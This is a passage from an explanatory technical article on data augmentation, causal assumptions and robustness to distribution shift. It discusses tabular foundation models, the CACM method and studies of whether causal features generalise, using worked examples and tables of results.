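A hard intervention with a constant is weaker than the random repainting in the running example. Suppose that half the training images are originals and half come from an environment in which every figure is red. In the originals, red is usually a sign of label 1 and green of label 0. Among the pooled red figures, colour agrees with the label in only 63% of cases, so shape predicts the label better. But every green figure comes from the original images, where colour still agrees with the label 90% of the time. The most accurate rule for the pooled data therefore uses shape for red figures and colour for green ones. If colour agrees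 with the label in only 10% of images seen in deployment, this rule is 42.5% accurate, compared with 75% after random repainting.

Li and colleagues compared TAFFY with other methods on six collections of classification datasets and five of regression datasets. TAFFY had the best average rank in all eleven collections. On the TALENT classification datasets, its average rank was 3.73, ahead of TabICLv2 at 4.59 and TabPFN3 at 4.62. These are general benchmarks, so the results show that the network predicts well but don't show whether it is robust to distribution shifts.

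The training is not designed for robustness to new environments either. Every environment contributes the same share of labelled and unlabelled rows, so the network never has to predict for an environment missing from the labelled data. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, by contrast, is trained for this kind of extrapolation.

Two comparisons show that the pooled tables are useful. To measure what each part of TAFFY contributes, Li and colleagues ranked three versions of it separately against the same four competitors on TALENT. Adding the pooled tables to a plain network improved its average rank from 2.40 to 2.17, and also changing the network's architecture improved it to 2.07. The second comparison was between a network trained on the pooled tables and one trained on the same kinds of environments but with only one per table. The network trained on pooled tables ranked better at the end of training,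 and its lead had grown over time. The benefit therefore comes partly from seeing contrasting environments side by side. Neither comparison separates the effect of the interventions from that of the reweighting, so resampling could account for much of the gain, as it did for selective mixup.

Training on interventional data does not guarantee robustness, as the partly repainted images in the running example showed. *RepLIn* (2025) similarly found that networks trained on both observational and interventional data could do much worse on the interventional data. Ordinary training treats the two kinds of example alike and ignores the independence that an intervention creates. RepLIn adds a penalty to enforce this independence. Among repainted images, for instance, the network's features for colour should be independent of its features for shape.

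### Mixing rows from two causal models

All the environments in a TAFFY table share one underlying causal model, whereas *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) mixes rows from two different causal models. This is the most literal case of mixing across causal structures, but its purpose is causal discovery, so the network reads a table and outputs a causal graph rather than label predictions.

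A nominal 5% of FoundCause's simulated tables with more than two variables combine rows from two models with the same number of variables. The correct answer for such a table is the union of the two graphs. If *A* causes *B* in one model and *B* causes *C* in the other, the network should report both arrows. If an arrow points in opposite directions in the two models, the network should report no arrow and mark the pair as having a hidden common cause. The union can contain a cycle of three or more variables, although neither model does.

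Unlike mixup, this procedure doesn't average rows or use fractional labels. It labels an arrow as fully present even if the arrow applies to only some of the rows. The aim is to train the network to handle mixed populations, such as patients whose illnesses have different causes.

Another 8% of the tables pool observations from three to six experimental conditions. Each condition except one shifts the averages of one to three variables. Pooling can create correlations that no single condition contains. Suppose two unrelated variables each have variance 1, and one of two equally common conditions raises both by 2. In the pooled rows, each variable has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. The unrecorded condition acts as a confounder, like the country in the cow-and-camel example, and FoundCause is trained to report it as one. TAFFY's pooled tables can contain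 the same kind of correlation, but its network is trained only to predict the label.

Blöbaum and colleagues tested FoundCause on 14 real and partly simulated datasets with reference graphs. They scored the predicted arrows with F1, which penalises both false and missed arrows. FoundCause averaged 0.531, compared with 0.516 for the best competitor, and scored highest on three of the datasets. It also identified the cause correctly in 78 of 102 real pairs of variables.

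The main ablations removed parts of the network, such as the module for hidden confounders, but kept the training tables the same, so they do not show whether the mixed tables help.

The scores also indicate how risky augmenting data with an inferred graph would be. If a method with an F1 of 0.53 predicts as many false arrows as it misses true ones, about 47% of its predicted arrows are wrong, and it misses about 47% of the true ones. CRB would build these errors into every row it generated.

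### From simulated to real drugs

Training on simulated interventions is useful only if it carries over to real ones. Drug experiments are a demanding test because a drug may act on several genes at once, and researchers often do not know which. In *PerturbPFN*, Gao, Hernández-Lobato and Guo (2026) trained a network without any real drug-response data to predict how drugs change gene activity in a cell.

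Their simulator is much more specialised than TAFFY's. It generates networks of genes with the modular structure that biologists expect, and drugs that act directly on only a few genes. Similar drugs tend to have similar targets. Each drug adds a shift *ψ* to the equation of every gene it targets:

*x*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(parents of *x*ᵢ) + *ψ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

The size of the shift follows a standard dose–response curve, and its effects spread through the network to other genes. The simulator also imitates the noise and many zero readings of single-cell measurements. It simulates each cell with and without the drug using the same random noise, so the difference between the two versions is due to the drug alone. These pairs are counterfactual examples in the strict sense, which no laboratory can produce because measuring a cell usually destroys it.

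PerturbPFN infers a gene network from measured responses to some drugs. For a new drug or dose, it then predicts which genes the treatment targets and how strongly, and calculates how the effects spread. It does this without further training.

On 1,024 new simulated experiments, the network identified drug targets well, with an F1 of 0.76. It recovered the gene network poorly, with an F1 of only 0.33 even when Gao and colleagues specified how many arrows to report. The predicted changes in gene activity were in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the true changes, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

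The test on real data used 12 combinations of cell line and drug, held out at the highest dose. PerturbPFN was competitive with specialised methods on all three measures of accuracy, and it scored best at matching the overall distribution of gene activity. This is encouraging evidence that a network can learn from simulated interventions how to predict the effects of real ones, although 12 cases is a small sample. The network carried over a way of analysing such experiments rather than knowledge of particular drugs, so it still needed real responses to other treatments as input.

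The comparison also does not show which part of the simulator mattered. Training a model on the same simulated genes without interventions would show how much the interventions contributed, and training one on generic graphs would show how much the biological detail contributed. The model recovered gene networks poorly even in simulations that matched its training data exactly. This suggests that accurate predictions of a drug's effects are weak evidence that a model has found the mechanism behind them.

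## What the training data cannot tell an augmentation method

Repainting the figures in the running example raised accuracy in use from 10% to 75%, but only because somebody had already decided that colour was the nuisance feature. The training data fit the opposite decision equally well.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose the figures are fruit, either round or long and either red or green. As before, shape agrees with the label in 75% of the training images and colour in 90%.

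In the first world, the label is the fruit's variety. Shape is a fairly reliable sign of variety, while colour depends on the lamp in the packing shed. The training sheds mostly used a reddish lamp for one variety and a greenish lamp for the other. The sheds where the model is used mostly do the reverse, so only 10% of images there have the colour that went with their label in training.

In the second world, the label is ripeness. Fruit usually turns red as it ripens, wherever it grows, so colour still agrees with the label 90% of the time in use. Shape depends on the variety, and the round variety happened to ripen first in the training season. In use, the long variety ripens first, so shape agrees with the label only 25% of the time.

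| Training images | Accuracy in use, colour is the nuisance | Accuracy in use, colour marks ripeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original (the model follows colour) | 10% | 90% |
| Colour randomised (the model follows shape) | 75% | 25% |

No algorithm that uses only the training images can determine which world they come from. At deployment, for every combination of shape and colour, the share of images with label 1 in one world equals the share with label 0 in the other. Any rule's accuracies in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so no rule can be more than 50% accurate in both. More images from the same source or a larger network would not change this.

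The causal assumption therefore comes from the choice of augmentation. The same problem appears in Chen and colleagues' counterexample for graphs, where swapping the names of two subgraphs left the data unchanged. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), researchers typically call a correlation spurious when it does not hold at test time. Under that definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on where the model will be used, which the training data do not record.

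### Where the missing assumption can come from

Data from several domains help if the relation that will fail in use already varies between them. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time on one farm and 80% on another, while shape stays at 75%, this suggests that colour is the unreliable feature. But if the two farms used the same lamps and grew different varieties, shape would look unstable and colour stable, even in the first world, where colour is the feature that will fail.

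A real intervention seems more decisive if it is well chosen. Painting a green fruit red changes neither its variety nor its ripeness, so this experiment gives the same result in both worlds. It shows that colour does not cause the label, which is also true of many stable features. A better experiment would record one fruit's colour as it ripens under a constant lamp. Its result might still not hold for a variety that stays green when ripe.

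Physical knowledge can show that an edit is safe. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a network that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied between clinics, possibly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Lighting does not alter blood vessels, so an augmentation can vary brightness but must not change the number of damaged vessels. The same edit may be wrong for another task. Wang and Veitch note that changing a bird's colour may change its species. Darkening a finished photograph may also fail to reproduce the grain of one taken in a dim room.

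Expert judgement is often the only option left, and experts disagree even about Colored MNIST, whose construction is public. Wang and Veitch classify it as anticausal, while *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) uses a graph in which the digit's shape causes the label. The difference matters in practice. In a simplified version of the dataset, Wang and Veitch found that invariant risk minimisation failed when label frequencies differed between training sets and the method did not correct for this.

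If the assumption is right, augmentation can work without knowledge of the causal graph. Wang and Veitch prove that, whatever the graph, a set of edits that covers every value of the nuisance features and changes nothing else leads to the best predictor that ignores those features. The proof also requires either a strict penalty for different outputs on edited versions of the same input, or that no part of the input depends on an interaction between the nuisance features and the label. They acknowledge that listing all the edits is usually impossible because the nuisance features are unknown.

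Ilse and colleagues' results on PACS go against the general claim that label-preserving augmentation won't hurt performance in new domains. Random rotations sharply reduced accuracy, even though a rotated dog is still a dog.

### Several attributes that shift at once

When nobody can edit a nuisance feature, a method can penalise the model if its internal features are statistically related to the nuisance. This requires more causal knowledge than a perfect edit, because the right penalty depends on why the nuisance and the label are correlated.

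Kaur and colleagues study recorded attributes, such as colour, rotation or hospital, that affect the image but do not cause the label. An attribute can relate to the label in four ways. The table shows whether the features that cause the label are then independent of the attribute, both overall and among examples with the same label:

| Relation between attribute and label | Independent overall | Independent within each label |
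|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The label causes the attribute | No | Yes |
| A hidden factor causes both | Yes | No |
| The selection of the data links them | No | Yes |

Neither column is all "yes", so a method that always enforces the same kind of independence will be wrong for some datasets. Kaur and colleagues prove this for any single independence constraint, even when only one attribute shifts. FIXED, which removes information about the domain before blending, enforces overall independence regardless of the graph.

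As an example of the third row, suppose shape and a hidden factor are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and colour takes the hidden factor's value. When shape and the hidden factor match, the label takes their value; otherwise it is random. Shape and colour are independent overall but dependent within each label. Among images with label 1, shape is 1 in two thirds of those with colour 1 and in all of those with colour 0. A penalty that enforced independence from colour within each label would therefore discourage the model from using shape.

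If the causal features themselves vary between domains, for example because one hospital treats more women, only comparisons within the same domain remain valid.

Kaur and colleagues turn this analysis into a method called CACM. The user specifies how each attribute relates to the label, and CACM selects the matching constraint and penalises differences in the model's output distribution across values of the attribute.

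They tested it on three image datasets, changing one attribute or two. For MNIST, the colour depended on the label and the rotation did not. Small NORB contains photographs of toys, where lighting depended on the kind of toy and the viewing angle did not. For Waterbirds, they added weather effects to half of the training images and all of the test images. The scores are accuracy in an unseen domain, in percent, or worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds:

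| What shifts | ERM | Mixup | Best of 14 competing methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: colour | 30.9 | 25.1 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| MNIST: rotation | 61.9 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| MNIST: both | 25.2 | 21.1 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Small NORB: lighting | 65.5 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Small NORB: angle | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Small NORB: both | 64.0 | 57.1 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds: background | 66.0 | 74.2 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
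| Waterbirds: background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

CACM's advantage was large when the label influenced the attribute and negligible when the two were unrelated, as the theory predicts. Mixup's effect was inconsistent: it was the best baseline on Waterbirds with weather effects, but worse than ERM on the other two datasets when both attributes shifted. On MNIST with both shifts, even CACM was only slightly better than guessing between the two labels.

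Kaur and colleagues also tested CACM with the wrong constraints. For lighting on small NORB, the correct constraint compares images that share both a label and a domain, and it gave 85.4% accuracy. Comparing images that share only a label gave 79.7%, comparing those that share only a domain gave 76.2%, and comparing images without either restriction gave 72.7%. They conclude that incorrect constraints hurt generalisation, but all three incorrect constraints still beat ERM's 65.5%. When they swapped the roles of lighting and angle in the task with both shifts, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, close to ERM's 64.0%. In these experiments, a mistaken graph removed much of CACM's advantage over ERM but did not push accuracy below ERM's.

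That may be because the validation data followed the test distribution, so tuning could keep a harmful penalty weak. When Kaur and colleagues increased the weight of a wrong constraint, accuracy dropped below 40%. A user without labelled data from the new domain could not tune the penalty this way.

The training data show whether an attribute is correlated with the label, but this is only part of what CACM needs. If the causal features also vary between domains, the data cannot show which of the last three rows of the table applies, so a person has to decide. CACM also cannot remove the influence of unrecorded attributes, and the Whac-A-Mole experiments showed that this influence may grow when the model stops using a recorded one. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) describes a similar difficulty for methods that imitate interventions, since a perfect intervention on several spurious features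 at once is hard to emulate.

### Whether removing unstable features pays

Knowing which features are causal does not settle whether a model should use only those. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models with different sets of features on 16 prediction tasks. They used tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and tested each model in a domain absent from training. Leaving out a column has the same effect as a perfect augmentation that randomises it, so the comparison shows the best such an augmentation could achieve.

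They classified the features by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. For predicting whether somebody has a diagnosis of diabetes, the groups included:

- Causal: education, sex, marital status and former smoking.
- Arguably causal: all of the above, plus features such as obesity, diet and exercise, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis.
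- Anticausal: high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance, which diabetes makes more likely.

Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new one, allowing for statistical error. Models that used only the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last. Accuracy dropped at least as much from the training domains to the new one with causal features as with all features, and on seven tasks it dropped significantly more.

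Five tasks had anticausal features, and these gave the most surprising result. On their own, they predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks, so a feature that is unreliable alone can still be useful in combination with others.

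Methods that try to find stable features automatically did not help either. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that infer causes from data usually found none. One listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which is backwards.

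The result is partly due to how little information the causal sets contained. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classified only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and on seven of the 16 tasks the causal models almost always predicted the more common label. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison, with 1,445 features for hospital deaths, and they did not beat the full set either. In case they had misclassified some features, Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none significantly outperformed the full set. The exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and they left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the improvement came from removing a causal feature.

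These findings do not contradict the theory, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. The guarantee for causal predictors concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. It holds when the table includes all the direct causes of the label and their effect on the label stays the same. When the shift is mild, spurious features remain informative, so a model that ignores them loses accuracy. The tasks may not have included shifts large enough for the guarantee to matter.

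Nastl and Hardt offer another explanation, that if every domain is a reweighting of the others, the most accurate predictor is the same in all of them. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features determine the label without error, but not in general. In the running example, the images in use are also a reweighting of the training images, because the same combinations of shape, colour and label occur in both. But the most accurate rule changes from following colour to predicting the opposite of what colour suggests, which is right for 90% of the images in use.

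The effect of the causes on the label can also change. Nastl and Hardt cite studies in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) addresses this problem using unlabelled data from the new domain. The method looks for a variable that the label affects in the same way in every domain. Suppose a sensor reads 10 on average for ripe fruit and 4 for unripe fruit on every farm. If the readings for fruit of a certain size average 7 on a new farm, half of that fruit must be ripe, even if size was related to ripeness differently on the training farms. Goddard and Xiang report that the method consistently outperformed the alternatives in simulations and on data from the Causal Chamber. But unlabelled data cannot confirm that the sensor behaves the same way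 on the new farm.

### Where the trade-off turns

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example that shows how large a shift must be before removing a feature pays. The target has two causes and two effects, as a disease has causes and symptoms:

*Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + noise

*X*₃ = *Y* + noise

*X*₄ = *Y* + noise

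Every noise term has variance 1, as do *X*₁ and *X*₂. In the new domain, *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ each receive an extra shift of size *t*, while the equations for *Y* and *X*₄ stay the same.

With all four features, the best predictor from the training data is (*X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃ + *X*₄)/3, which has a mean squared error of 1/3. The shifts in the two causes do no harm because *Y* moves with them. The extra shift in *X*₃ moves the prediction by *t*/3 without changing *Y*, so the error rises to

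1/3 + *t*²/9

Without *X*₃, the error is 1/2 however large the shift. The full model is therefore better as long as *t*²/9 is less than 1/6, which means *t* below √(3/2), or about 1.22. A model that uses only the two causes has an error of 1, so it beats the full model only when *t* exceeds √6, or about 2.45. The last column shows what happens if somebody removes *X*₄ by mistake and keeps *X*₃:

| Shift *t* | All features | Without *X*₃ | Causes only | Without *X*₄ (mistaken) |
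|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2.45 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.50 |

At every size of shift, the mistaken choice is worse than using every feature, because the model then relies more heavily on the feature that shifts. An augmentation method cannot detect the mistake from the training data, since *X*₃ and *X*₄ behave identically there. Keeping only the causes avoids this risk, but it triples the error when there is no shift. This may be why causal features did so poorly in Nastl and Hardt's comparison.

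Having several training domains can also mislead here. Suppose two domains differ only in the average of *X*₁. Every set of features that includes *X*₁ then has the same relation to *Y* in both domains. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only the features common to all such sets, would select *X*₁ alone. The resulting predictor has an error of 2 + *t*² in the new domain because it does not account for the shift in *X*₂. Invariant risk minimisation drops no features and gives the same predictor as ordinary training.

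A few labelled examples from the new domain can resolve the choice. Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that if two candidate models differ in error by Δ, a number of examples proportional to 1/Δ is enough to benefit from the better one, provided the sample also meets a minimum size that depends on the number of features. With far fewer than 1/Δ examples, no algorithm can do so reliably. In the example, choosing between the full model and the one without *X*₃ takes about 40 times as many examples at *t* = 1.3 as at *t* = 3, but the wrong choice at *t* = 1.3 adds only about 0.02 to the error.

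Causal knowledge is still useful here because it shortens the list of candidates. In simulations with only four labelled examples and shifts of intermediate size, the procedure did worse than the model without *X*₃, and the gap was larger when it had more candidates. With eight examples, it came much closer to that model's performance. Kostin and colleagues also tried the procedure on gene activity data, where hidden confounding was so strong that no set of features passed the invariance test, so they had to start from all 512 possible sets.

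### Tests that could expose a mistaken augmentation

The usual test, on a randomly held-out part of the training data, cannot reveal a mistaken choice between shape and colour, because colour scores 90% and shape 75% in both worlds. It also misses features that never vary in training. In an example from *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), a model trained only on people with black hair became less confident when everyone in the test had grey hair.

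Holding out a whole domain is a stronger test, but it detects only differences that the recorded domains contain. If colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in the held-out domain, the test would still favour colour over shape. It would favour shape only if the agreement fell below 75%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows a related problem on Colored MNIST. Standard methods did badly on a domain with reversed colours, and adding a training domain where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time did not fix this. Adding another reversed domain brought the worst score much closer to the typical one. The same method can therefore look fragile or robust depending on which domains a benchmark includes.

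A held-out domain may also be less new than it seems. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that information about the test domain can leak into the evaluation, and that the standard definition of the task does not address pretrained weights. Choosing a method's settings by their test scores also leaks information. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and reports that carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods of the time on seven datasets.

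Developers can also change the colours in test images and count how often the predictions change. This measures how much a model relies on colour, but not whether it should rely on it. A model trained on repainted images would pass this test in both worlds, including the one where it is only 25% accurate in use, because the test is based on the same assumption as the augmentation.

Having people label the edited images without seeing the originals is more informative. Most people would label a ripe fruit repainted green as unripe, and the conflict with the stored label would expose the mistake. The check would also catch a recoloured bird that now looks like another species. It would not catch the rotated dogs, which people still label correctly, or damage to details people cannot see, such as fine texture in a scan.

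The most direct test uses labelled examples from the place where the model will work. Developers can train one model with colour randomised and another with shape randomised, then label only the images on which the two disagree. In the fruit example, they disagree on 70% of the images in use, and the better model is right in 96% of those cases in either world. A majority vote over five such images would pick the better model more than 99.9% of the time. If the better model were right in only 55% of the disagreements, developers would need about 270 of these images to pick it with 95% confidence. The comparison should also include a model trained on the same examples without the edits, as in Teney and colleagues' selective-sampling control, because the edited set may help only by changing how often each group appears.

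Training data covers only the conditions at the time it was collected. Data from this season's fruit, for example, cannot show that next season's variety stays green when ripe.
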